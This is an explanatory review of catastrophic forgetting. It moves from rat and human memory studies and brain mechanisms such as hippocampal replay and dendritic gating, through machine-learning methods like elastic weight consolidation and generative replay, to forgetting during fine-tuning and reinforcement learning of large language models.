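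Catastrophic forgetting may affect other animals too. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They took as long to adjust to the second change as to the first, with no sign that they remembered the original delay. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly. A simple backpropagation network would behave in almost the same way.

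A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that networks usually forget more than people do under the same training. In the Near condition, every standard network switched to the new rule, compared with about half the people. In the tree experiment, people benefited from a training order that made a network forget. All of these tasks were new to the participants and took less than an hour or so to learn. Forgetting a rule learned 20 minutes earlier is very different from losing the ability to add, which is closer to what happened to McCloskey and Cohen's network.

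Time may be part of the reason. According to the movement study, a skill can become more resistant to interference after it has been learned, a process called consolidation. Standard networks have no such process, so a weight that has supported a correct answer for a million training steps changes as easily as one adjusted a moment ago.

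## How brains and algorithms protect earlier learning

Brains could protect old knowledge in at least three ways. They could rehearse it while learning something new, make the synapses that support it harder to change, or store new knowledge in different neurons or on different branches of the same neurons. Machine learning has methods based on each idea, though they often resemble the biology only loosely.

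### Fast and slow learning systems

In 1995 McClelland and colleagues proposed that mammals have two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, through large changes in its synapses, while the neocortex changes only slightly each time. Later, during sleep, rest or deliberate recall, the hippocampus reinstates the cortical activity that accompanied the experience. Each time, the cortical synapses change a little more, until the cortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

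The cortex and hippocampus also represent experiences differently. In the cortex, similar things activate overlapping sets of neurons, so knowledge about one bird helps in learning about another. In the hippocampus, far fewer neurons are active at once, and two similar experiences can activate mostly different ones. This lets the hippocampus learn quickly with little interference, but makes it worse at finding what experiences have in common.

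Much of the evidence comes from people with amnesia. In the 1950s a surgeon removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of a patient's brain. The patient, known as HM, could no longer form lasting memories of new events and lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. His older memories and general intelligence seemed intact. People with similar damage can still gradually learn skills, such as tracing a figure they see in a mirror, and can judge as well as anyone else whether a new item belongs to a category they have studied. Both findings fit the idea that a slow cortical system can learn without the hippocampus.

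The loss of earlier memories after hippocampal damage extends back 15 years or more in some severe human cases, and days or weeks in rats. In three studies, animals with hippocampal damage remembered better when more time had passed between learning and surgery. In two of these studies, rats that had surgery within a day of learning performed at chance, while those that had it later did much better. Something outside the hippocampus must therefore have strengthened between learning and surgery. This contradicts the idea that the brain stores every memory twice from the start, with one copy in the hippocampus that fades quickly and another elsewhere that fades slowly. If it did, damage to the hippocampus would leave only the slowly fading copy, which should be strongest for recent events.

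McClelland and colleagues used a simulation to show why the cortex should learn slowly. They trained a backpropagation network on facts about eight plants and animals, then taught it about the penguin, a bird that can swim but not fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned the new facts quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. Mixing the penguin facts with the original ones made learning much slower but hardly disturbed what the network had learned before.

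They also cite unpublished observations by the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich, who found that highly repetitive movements made neurons in the relevant part of sensory cortex respond more similarly. The affected limb lost coordination, and practising varied exercises restored it. These findings resemble the penguin simulation, but they are a weak test of the theory because they concern movement and touch rather than factual knowledge.

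### Replay during sleep

If the hippocampus trains the cortex, its activity patterns should recur after an experience. In 1989 Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson found that place cells that were active while a rat explored were also more active when it slept. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton later recorded 50 to 100 place cells at a time while rats foraged on a circular platform and while they slept before and afterwards. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* reports that cells that fired together on the platform tended to fire together again during the sleep that followed.

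The cells also fire in the same order as they did when the animal ran along a track, according to *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay*. In slow-wave sleep, this replay mostly occurs during sharp-wave ripples, bursts of fast electrical activity that last about 80 milliseconds. *Sleep smart* reports that replay in the hippocampus is coordinated with replay in the cortex, as the theory requires, and that brain scans show signs of reactivation in sleeping people.

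*Memory consolidation from seconds to weeks* cites experiments in which interrupting replay with electrical stimulation impaired rats' memory, which suggests that replay helps make memories last. In *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay*, ripples largely continued in sleep-deprived rats, but reactivation of a recent maze experience was almost absent in four of seven sessions and faded faster than normal in the other three.

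This is good evidence that replay helps animals retain recent experiences, but less direct evidence that it prevents catastrophic forgetting. The theory also requires the cortex to keep practising older knowledge, either through replay or because the animal keeps encountering it. A more specific test would be to block replay while an animal learns a second task and check whether it forgets the first.

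### New facts that fit old knowledge

The cortex does not always need weeks to absorb new information. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues taught rats where to find different flavours of food in an arena. *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* reports that once the rats knew one set of locations, they could rapidly consolidate new flavour–location pairs, but only if these were compatible with the old ones. According to *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, the later memories no longer depended on the hippocampus. Psychologists call such a framework of existing knowledge a schema. People also remember many kinds of material, including film clips and faces paired with places, better when it fits a schema.

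McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, used simplified neural networks to explain how a network that usually learns slowly could sometimes learn quickly. Part of a new item may lie along directions of activity that the network already uses, and the network can learn that part quickly without rehearsing old items. Anything that requires a new direction still needs gradual practice, mixed with old items. For example, a network that knows about robins can learn about sparrows quickly because the two share almost everything, but it needs more gradual practice to learn how penguins differ from the birds it knows. Rehearsal can also concentrate on the items that the new one resembles, such as other birds, which takes much less practice than rehearsing everything.

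This revises the theory but keeps its central claim. It is less certain whether the cortex can learn this way entirely without the hippocampus. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* finds that word learning without the hippocampus tends to be weak or hard to replicate, although the wider literature suggests that cortical routes help with material that fits a schema.

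### Replay in artificial networks

The simplest machine version, experience replay, stores some old examples and mixes them with new ones during training. Game-playing programs also use it within a single task, because consecutive moments of a game are so alike that training on them in order works badly. In the two-task example from the previous section, rehearsing task A while learning task B lets the network find weights that solve both.

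As the number of tasks grows, replay gives each old task less practice unless batches get larger or training gets longer. If half of every batch of 100 images is old material, each old task gets ten images when there are five earlier tasks, but only one when there are 50. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, also objected that the number of stored memories would have to grow with the number of tasks.

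Generative replay, which Hanul Shin and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids storing examples. A second network, the generator, learns to produce images like those in the first task. When the next task begins, the old generator produces imitations of earlier images and the old classifier labels them. A new classifier and a new generator then train on a mixture of these imitations and real images from the new task. Each new generator learns partly from the previous one's output, so mistakes can build up. If each stage preserved 95% of the useful detail, about 60% would remain after ten stages.

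Experience replay is an imperfect model of the hippocampus because it usually stores exact, correctly labelled copies of past examples. McClelland and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus instead stores a compressed summary of cortical activity, and that return connections rebuild the full pattern from this summary. Generative replay also rebuilds experiences from learned weights, but its generator learns slowly and has to avoid forgetting, whereas in their theory the hippocampus stores single events quickly.

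### Synapses that persist after learning

Rehearsal might be unnecessary if the synapses behind an old skill changed less. Kirkpatrick and colleagues review evidence from mice that some synapses persist. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, small bumps on a dendrite. When a mouse learns a new skill, some spines grow larger. The enlarged spines remain while the animal learns other tasks, and the skill can last for months. When researchers selectively erased these spines, the mice lost the skill.

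The erasure experiments are good evidence that these synapses help store the skill, but they don't show that the brain measures each synapse's importance and protects it accordingly. A spine might also last because later tasks happened to use different synapses.

Theorists have proposed ways for a synapse to become harder to change, a property called metaplasticity. To see why this is useful, imagine a synapse that is either weak or strong. Each new memory calls for one of these states at random, and the synapse switches to it with probability q. After t further memories, the remaining trace of the first is on average

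q × (1 − q)ᵗ

A synapse that learns quickly also forgets quickly. With q = 0.1, the trace starts at 0.1 and falls to about 0.0005 after 50 more memories, whereas with q = 0.01 it starts at 0.01 and falls only to about 0.006.

In the cascade model that Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott published in 2005, each synapse is either weak or strong, but each strength has several hidden levels that differ in how likely the synapse is to switch. Repeated events that would strengthen an already strong synapse, or weaken an already weak one, move it to deeper levels, where it is less likely to switch. A new synapse can therefore change easily, while one with a consistent history resists change.

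Marcus Benna and Fusi extended the idea in 2016. In their model, each synapse has a chain of internal variables that behave like beakers of water connected by tubes. New learning quickly changes the level in the first beaker, and the change spreads slowly into larger beakers behind it, which later pull the first one back toward its old level. Both models are local because they use only the synapse's own history. But a synapse could be strengthened many times without having much effect on behaviour, so a consistent history does not mean that it is important.

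### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed an artificial counterpart called elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. After the network learns task A, the method records each weight's value, wᵢ*, and estimates its importance, Fᵢ. While the network learns task B, it minimises

L = L_B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where L_B is the loss on task B and λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights.

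*Continual Learning* (2020) describes how to calculate the importance Fᵢ from the Fisher information matrix. The network processes examples from the old task, and the method samples answers from the network's output probabilities instead of using the correct answers. For each weight, it squares the slope of the log probability of each sampled answer and averages the squares. Near a minimum, this average approximates the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weight changes.

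In the two-task example, task A uses the input (1, 0), and training on it gives weights of (1, 0). Moving the first weight changes the answer and moving the second has no effect, so F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. Task B has the input (1, 1) and a target of 0, so the loss becomes

L = ½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

The first term is zero when the weights sum to zero, and the second is zero when w₁ is 1. Only (1, −1) makes both terms zero, and it solves both tasks for any positive λ. Protecting both weights equally works much worse. With λ = 1, it leads to (0.67, −0.33), which gives 0.67 instead of 1 for task A and 0.33 instead of 0 for task B.

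With λ = 1, the penalty in this example equals the loss on task A, so EWC follows the same path as training on both tasks at once, including the temporary drop in the answer to A from 1 to 0.71. A larger λ reduces the drop. With λ = 10 and the same learning rate of 0.1, the answer never falls below 0.9.

The result also depends on the order of the tasks. Suppose the neuron learns B first, starting from weights of (0, 0). Its output is already correct, so the weights don't change. Moving either weight alone would change the answer to B, so both have an importance of 1. When the neuron then learns A, EWC with λ = 1 stops at (0.5, 0), which gives 0.5 for both tasks. Moving the weights in opposite directions would have preserved the answer to B, but EWC treats each weight separately and penalises that change too. A full Fisher matrix would record how the weights jointly affect the output, but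 for a network with a million weights it would need a trillion entries instead of a million.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on a series of tasks, each using MNIST images with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Ordinary training caused severe forgetting, and protecting every weight equally left the network too little freedom to learn new tasks. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence, and its errors increased only modestly. When two tasks shuffled most of the image differently, the network used different weights for them in the early layers but shared weights near the output.

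The team also trained game-playing programs on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. Each game was worth at most one point, given for human-level play. Without EWC, the total score stayed below one, while programs with EWC learned to play several games. These programs also replayed past experience within each game and had a few weights specific to each game, so EWC was not the only thing helping them. Adding noise to weights that EWC had rated unimportant still damaged play, which suggests that it underestimated the importance of some weights.

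Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) also has only a limited likeness to a synapse. In a deep network, calculating how important each weight is requires backpropagation, so EWC needs a solution to the credit assignment problem before it can protect any weights. The standard version also needs a signal that a task has ended. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) calls the method promising but notes that questions about its theory and wider use remain unresolved.

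### Why protected weights are not enough for new classes

EWC does badly in class-incremental learning. When a network learns the MNIST digits in pairs and reaches the last pair, 8 and 9, it can reduce its loss by lowering its scores for the other eight digits on every image. EWC's penalty on changing weights slows this, but it provides no examples of those digits to push their scores back up.

Even perfect protection of the old weights would not be enough for a network to tell a 2 from an 8, because that requires information about both digits. Replay provides this information, unlike a penalty on the weights.

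Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias showed the difference in 2019 by comparing methods on these pairs of digits. In the class-incremental version, EWC scored about 20%, the same as a network with no protection, while generative replay scored about 91%. When the network was given the pair each digit came from, both methods scored about 99%. A method that does well in one setting may therefore do poorly in another.

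### Synapses that track uncertainty

A more recent method, MESU (metaplasticity from synaptic uncertainty), removes the need to mark the end of a task. The French research organisation CNRS publicised it in *Apprentissage continu des IA* (2026) as inspired by biological synapses. The underlying study is *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues, 2025).

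In MESU, each weight has a mean value and a variance that represents uncertainty about it. The variance takes the place of the learning rate:

change in the mean ≈ −variance × slope of the loss

A small extra term pulls each weight's mean toward a starting value. Weights that the data have closely determined become certain and change slowly, while uncertain ones can still change easily. A weight's certainty depends on the same curvature that EWC measures, but MESU updates that certainty continuously.

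Without forgetting, this would eventually freeze the network. Suppose a weight's certainty, defined as one divided by its variance, starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each example. After 99 examples the weight learns at a hundredth of its original speed, and after 9,999 at a ten-thousandth. Bonnet and colleagues call this rigidity "catastrophic remembering". MESU prevents it by gradually discounting old evidence. If only the last 1,000 examples counted, certainty would level off near 1,000 and the weight could keep learning.

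Bonnet and colleagues trained networks on 200 shuffled-pixel MNIST tasks in a row. C2N's *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025), a summary from the team's laboratory, reports that MESU finished with higher accuracy than established methods based on synaptic consolidation and learned the later tasks better. This is a useful improvement, especially since MESU did not need a signal when tasks changed. But all 200 tasks used the same ten answers. In the team's tests on CIFAR images, the network had separate outputs for each task, so it never had to choose between classes from different tasks. The results therefore don't show that MESU solves the class-incremental problem.

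The biological claim is also tentative. Some neuroscientists have suggested that synapses keep track of uncertainty, but MESU's performance can't show whether they do. The method also relies on ordinary gradients, so it may help explain how fast a synapse should learn, but it doesn't explain how the error reaches the synapse.

### Sparse activity and its cost

If each task activates a different set of neurons, learning one has little effect on the others. Suppose every task uses a random 10% of the neurons in each layer. Two tasks then share 10% of their active neurons but only 1% of the connections between active neurons, because both tasks must use the neurons at each end of a shared connection.

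Inhibition controls how sparse brain activity is. In *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability*, Marcos (2026) altered inhibition in the dentate gyrus, an input area of the hippocampus, in mice. Reducing inhibition during similar experiences helped the mice tell them apart later, but made their memories more vulnerable to interference, especially when there were many memories. Increasing inhibition made memories more stable but left similar experiences indistinguishable. Inhibition therefore involves a trade-off in a real circuit, but its effect on telling experiences apart is the opposite of what a simple rule that sparser activity separates memories better would predict.

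### Gating by context

A network can also use different neurons in different contexts. In 2018 Nicolas Masse, Gregory Grant and David Freedman silenced a different random 80% of a network's hidden neurons for each task. They also tested synaptic intelligence, a method similar to EWC that protects the weights whose changes have done most to reduce the loss during training. Over 100 shuffled-pixel tasks, average accuracy was about 61% with gating alone, 82% with synaptic intelligence alone and 95% with both. Gating alone was not enough because each neuron still took part in about 20 of the 100 tasks, but it made protecting weights more effective because fewer tasks used each weight.

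The random selection in that method ignores how tasks are related. *Avoiding Catastrophe* describes a network in which artificial dendrites learn to recognise contexts and raise or lower a neuron's activity accordingly. Only the most active neurons in each layer then pass on a signal. The same image can activate different neurons in different contexts, but two contexts can share some neurons, so learning can transfer between them.

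*Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* describes a model by Tiffany Hwu and Jeffrey Krichmar that combines gating with schemas. One part of the network learns to perform tasks. A second part, based on the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, sends the first a sparse pattern for each schema. Without those patterns, new tasks overwrite old ones. Existing knowledge therefore speeds up learning and helps determine where the network stores new information.

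### Learning on separate dendrites

Gating a whole neuron takes it out of use for some tasks, but gating its dendrites could let it serve several. In the two-task example, suppose the neuron has two dendritic branches, each with its own synapses from both inputs, and the context allows only one branch at a time to operate and learn. Task A changes the first branch's weights to (1, 0). The second branch starts at (0, 0), which already gives the correct answer to task B. Neither task can affect the other. However, this arrangement needs twice as many synapses and prevents transfer, because the second branch can't use anything the first has learned.

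Onasch, Miehl and colleagues built a more realistic model of this idea in *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (*Neuron*, published online August 2026). The model concerns assemblies, groups of strongly connected neurons that tend to become active together and may store a memory. Assemblies can share neurons, so forming a new one can damage the connections of an old one.

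SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) summarises the mechanism in a network of spiking neurons, where each excitatory neuron has several dendritic branches. Inhibitory neurons respond to the context and control which branches can change. When a context removes the inhibition from one branch, its synapses can learn, while inhibition protects the other branches. A neuron can then join different assemblies through different branches. Miehl's (2025) summary of the earlier preprint describes a network of 400 such neurons that formed stable assemblies this way.

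Partial input activated the simulated assemblies, and the network could link assemblies across brain areas without losing older ones. In another test, the model received sounds along with visual stimuli that were impossible to tell apart by sight alone. Context-specific assemblies in an area that received both kinds of input separated the ambiguous stimuli.

The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, covered the study in October and noted that experiments still need to confirm the mechanism (The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026)). Several of its components have some support:

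- **Inhibitory control:** Etter describes inhibitory neurons, called SOM cells, that target dendrites and can block plasticity there. Another type, VIP cells, inhibits the SOM cells. Attention and reward can activate VIP cells and so allow a dendrite to learn.
- **Storage on particular branches:** In mice, two memories formed close together in time tend to activate the same segments of dendrite, while unrelated memories do not, according to Neuroscience News' *Dendrites Link Memories Formed Close in Time*.
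- **Changes with learning:** Klimmt, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses*, found that fear conditioning reorganised inhibitory synapses on dendrites in the mouse hippocampus.

None of these findings shows that a context selects a branch and thereby protects an older memory. For example, the mouse recordings in *Anterior lateral motor cortex enables contextual decision-making via dynamic reconfiguration* could not distinguish a context that temporarily opens a dendritic gate from one that activates a pathway set up during earlier learning.

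*A dendritic disinhibitory circuit mechanism for pathway-specific gating*, a 2016 paper that models dendritic gating, makes two predictions that could help test the idea. SOM cells should respond differently to different contexts in some tasks, and disrupting the selective cells should impair choices that depend on context. An experimenter could test the 2026 model by removing inhibition from dendrites that store one task while a mouse learns another. If inhibition protects the first task, the mouse should then forget more of it.

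### Memory, task labels and accuracy

The 2019 comparison by van de Ven and Tolias shows how much the three approaches differ when tasks arrive in sequence. All the accuracies below are for MNIST digits learned in pairs:

| Method | Extra storage | Task known | Same question, task unknown | All digits, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 87% | 59% | 20% |
| EWC | Two numbers per weight | 99% | 64% | 20% |
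| Synaptic intelligence | A few numbers per weight | 99% | 65% | 20% |
| Context gating | A list of active neurons for each task | 99% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Generative replay | A second network | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| Stored examples, with a classifier that compares images | Up to 2,000 images | Not applicable | Not applicable | 95% |
| Training on all digits together | All the images | 100% | 98% | 98% |

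Replay clearly works better when the network isn't given the task's identity, and it can need less memory than EWC. A network with two hidden layers of 400 neurons has about 478,000 weights, and EWC stores two extra numbers for each, which take about 3.8 megabytes at ordinary precision. Two thousand MNIST images take about 1.6 megabytes. With photographs, replay can need more memory than EWC. EWC would add about 94 megabytes to a ResNet-18, while 2,000 uncompressed photographs at the usual ImageNet size would take about 300 megabytes.

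A system that needs task labels can sometimes infer them. In the Atari experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues' program inferred which game it was playing from what it observed, and giving it the correct label improved its total score only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another. Inferring the task is much harder when two tasks use the same images and differ only in the rule, as in some of the experiments that produced interference in people.

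## Forgetting in large language models

A large language model learns in stages, and each later stage can overwrite part of what the model learned earlier. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes the usual order. Developers first pretrain the model to predict text from an enormous collection. They then train it on examples of instructions and good answers, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Finally, they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Some developers also continue pretraining on a large body of text from one field, such as computer code. Researchers call the stages after pretraining "post-training".

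### Why shuffled training forgets less

During pretraining, developers mix web pages, books, code and other text, so each batch is a small sample of many subjects. Training rarely stays on one subject long enough to erase another, though uncommon facts can still fade. Wolfe writes in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* that later training is unlikely to cause forgetting if the new data resembles the original data, but very likely to cause it otherwise.

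Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, separated the effect of the training data's order from that of its content. They ran RL on small language models and saved the successful answers. They trained two fresh copies of each model on these answers, one in the order RL had produced them and the other in shuffled order. They measured forgetting as the drop from a model's best success rate on each test problem to its final rate.

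A Llama model with 3 billion parameters lost an average of 12.4 percentage points on programming problems when it trained on answers in order, but only 4.3 when the answers were shuffled. Its final success rate was 53.2% after ordered training and 57.0% after shuffled training. Shuffling reduced forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. In two of them, ordered training still gave the better final result because performance had peaked higher during training.

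### Conflicting measurements

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies of forgetting in language models and rated the forgetting high in seven, medium in two and low in one. In one of the seven, Yun Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters on a sequence of tasks, and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by about 10%.

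Wolfe describes another typical design, in which researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model with 7 billion parameters on seven sets of questions about images, one after another, without reusing data from earlier sets. Afterward, the model's average accuracy was 54%, and it had forgotten the earliest tasks the most.

Harmon and colleagues' own study, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, instead examined models that developers had already released. It compared nearly 30 pairs of models, one from before a stage of training and one from after, using about 100 sets of test questions. The team counted how many answers went from right to wrong (forgetting) and how many from wrong to right. An average score can hide both changes, because a model that loses 8% of its correct answers and gains as many new ones gets the same score.

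Lucky guesses can also look like forgetting if the model later guesses wrong. For questions with k options, the team estimated the share of such cases as

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

where a is the accuracy before training and b is the accuracy afterwards. With four options and a fall from 80% to 70%, this comes to 2%. If 15% of answers had gone from right to wrong, the corrected figure would be 13%. The team called forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that.

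| Training | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder, 32 billion parameters | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math, 7 billion | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1, 7 billion | 7.7% | 9.1% |
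| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Reasoning, large dataset of code | Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7 billion | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning, large dataset of mathematics | OpenMath2, 8 billion | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Most of the released models forgot fairly little, and many gained more than they lost. OpenMath2 is a clear exception. Before the training, it could answer about 54.5% of the questions without guessing, but it lost the ability to answer more than half of those. Severe forgetting can therefore occur in released models as well as in laboratory experiments.

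### Reasons for the disagreement

The breadth of the training data seems to explain much of the difference. Continual-learning experiments usually train on one narrow task at a time, while most developers train on many subjects at once. Among the released models, those trained only on mathematics or code generally forgot more than those trained on mixed data. Small datasets caused little forgetting, whatever their subject.

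Some apparent forgetting is a change in how the model answers. Harmon and colleagues found that a model trained on code might name a US president correctly and then carry on writing a program, which made the answer hard for the scoring software to find. Forgetting looked severe when they tested such models without example questions, but adding a few examples to show the expected format removed much of it.

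Two of the ten earlier studies reached similar conclusions. One traced the decline mainly to a weaker ability to follow instructions. In the other, Suhas Kotha and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt, rather than erasing its abilities. This resembles the hidden knowledge that savings tests reveal in smaller networks, although a user who needs the old behaviour still loses it.

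The labels also exaggerate the disagreement. Harmon and colleagues rated a 10% drop on MMLU as high forgetting when reviewing earlier work, but called anything up to 20% low or moderate in their own results. The measures differ too, because the MMLU drop is a net change in which gains offset losses. Released models are a favourable sample, since developers can discard a training run that damages too many skills.

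### Reinforcement learning and distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT and RL directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a larger robot-control model on picking up a can. Because a model trained more gently usually learns less and forgets less, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. As the new skill improved, performance on older tasks stayed almost the same with RL but fell substantially with SFT, most sharply when the new subject was mathematics.

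They explain this by how far each method moves the model from its original behaviour. They measure the distance on the new task with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) is the trained model's, and the sum covers all possible answers.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The original model gives them probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. RL rewards A and B equally, so it might reduce C to 1% while keeping A three times as likely as B. An SFT dataset might contain only answer B, which would push the probabilities toward 1%, 98% and 1%. Both models are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence is about 0.43 for the RL model and about 2.74 for the SFT model.

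The team tested this explanation on a small network that had learned to label digits as even or odd and to recognise pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could succeed in many ways. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, a similar KL curve explained 71%.

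They also calculated which correct digit labels would change the network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. So RL's advantage comes from the answers it trains on, and SFT can get the same advantage by training on suitable answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in two ways that could affect forgetting. It is on-policy, meaning that it trains on answers the current model produces, and it also makes wrong answers less likely. To separate these effects, researchers tested RL without penalties for wrong answers, and a method that used penalties but trained on answers from another source. Training on the model's own answers reduced forgetting with or without penalties, while penalties alone did not reduce it.

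The explanation also has some mathematical support. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, RL converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. But the proof assumes that a blend of any two allowed models is also an allowed model, which is not generally true of neural networks. It also uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting. The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof, though they don't explain why a large change on one task harms performance on another.

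### Later tests of the explanation

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that RL forgets significantly less than SFT across several tasks, model families and model sizes, and attributes this to RL's training on the model's own answers. In a simplified setting, however, SFT can forget less than RL if the original model has only one typical way of answering. RL forgets less when there are several, which is probably more realistic for a language model.

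In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on science questions, then searched it for the attention heads (units within an attention layer) that mattered for the task. The original model used 297 of its 576 heads. The model still used about 52% of those 297 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), compared with about 68% after reinforcement learning (RL). Yet the RL model had the larger KL divergence, so the researchers questioned whether KL divergence explains forgetting.

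This is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears. According to their methods section, they measured KL divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' rule concerns the new task, and they started RL from the model that had already gone through SFT, so the two methods had different starting points. The overlap between heads is also hard to interpret. The SFT model used about 265 heads, and its 52% overlap with the original heads is only slightly above the 46% expected from choosing that many at random. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would show how much of the difference between SFT and RL is noise.

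In October 2026, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reported that further RL caused negligible loss of instruction following in several reasoning models. By contrast, Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and RL among released models. Those models also differed in their data, starting points and amount of training, which could have hidden a real effect. Still, their result suggests that choosing broad data matters more in practice than choosing RL.

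RL can also cause forgetting when the task stays the same. Standard methods learn nothing from a problem if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so the problems that provide a useful training signal change as the model improves. The model's answers also change. Shen and colleagues found that a model can drift away from solutions it had already learned, even when developers keep drawing problems at random from the same set. If the model never produces a correct answer to a problem, RL has nothing to reward and can't restore the skill. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) also notes that RL can narrow the range of a model's behaviour.

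### Model size and longer pretraining

Larger models often forget less. In Harmon and colleagues' tests, forgetting after training on a small reasoning dataset fell from 7.7% in a model with 7 billion parameters to 5.3% with 14 billion and 3.9% with 32 billion. After continued pretraining on code, however, forgetting rose from 6.8% with 3 billion parameters to 7.6% with 7 billion and 8.0% with 14 billion, then fell to 6.4% with 32 billion. Luo and colleagues found that forgetting increased with size among their smaller models.

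Prolonged pretraining can make a model more likely to forget during fine-tuning, according to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. The loss rises more sharply around such a model's weights, so a weight change of the same size does more damage. Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning is one remedy, and *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) cites evidence that it preserves general abilities.

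### Mixing in old data

Replay works in language models much as it does in smaller networks, but developers who release a model's weights often keep its training data private. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public, on a mixture of new material, some of the original data and answers generated by the unmodified model. Developers could still use such generated answers for replay if they had no access to the original data.

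The timing of replay can also matter. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, scheduled replay by how much the weights had changed instead of by the number of training steps. This consistently reduced forgetting in models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters.

Shen and colleagues added replay to reinforcement learning by storing successful answers and training the models on them again. Replay reduced forgetting and made the models more likely to find at least one correct solution in many attempts. The models' success rate on a single attempt was similar or better.

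### Low-rank and sparse updates

Another approach limits how the weights can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original table of weights W and learns a correction that is the product of two much smaller tables:

new weights = W + BA

LoRA keeps a model's weight matrix W fixed and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W as a correction. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% of that number. The correction can still affect every entry in W, so training fewer weights doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its old skills. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, but usually learned less as well.

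RL's sparse weight updates don't explain why it forgets less, although some researchers had suggested they do. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity to the number format used in training. In a common 16-bit format, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 has no effect, because the result rounds back to 1. When they used a more precise format, RL changed the weights throughout the network but performed just as well.

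Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models is also unreliable. In Harmon and colleagues' tests, averaging helped slightly when the two models differed little. When the difference was about 20% as large as the original weights, the averaged model often repeated words or numbers without reaching an answer.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation trains a model to match an earlier version of itself, or the same model given different input (*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). It can make supervised fine-tuning more like reinforcement learning, because the training answers stay close to those the model would already produce.

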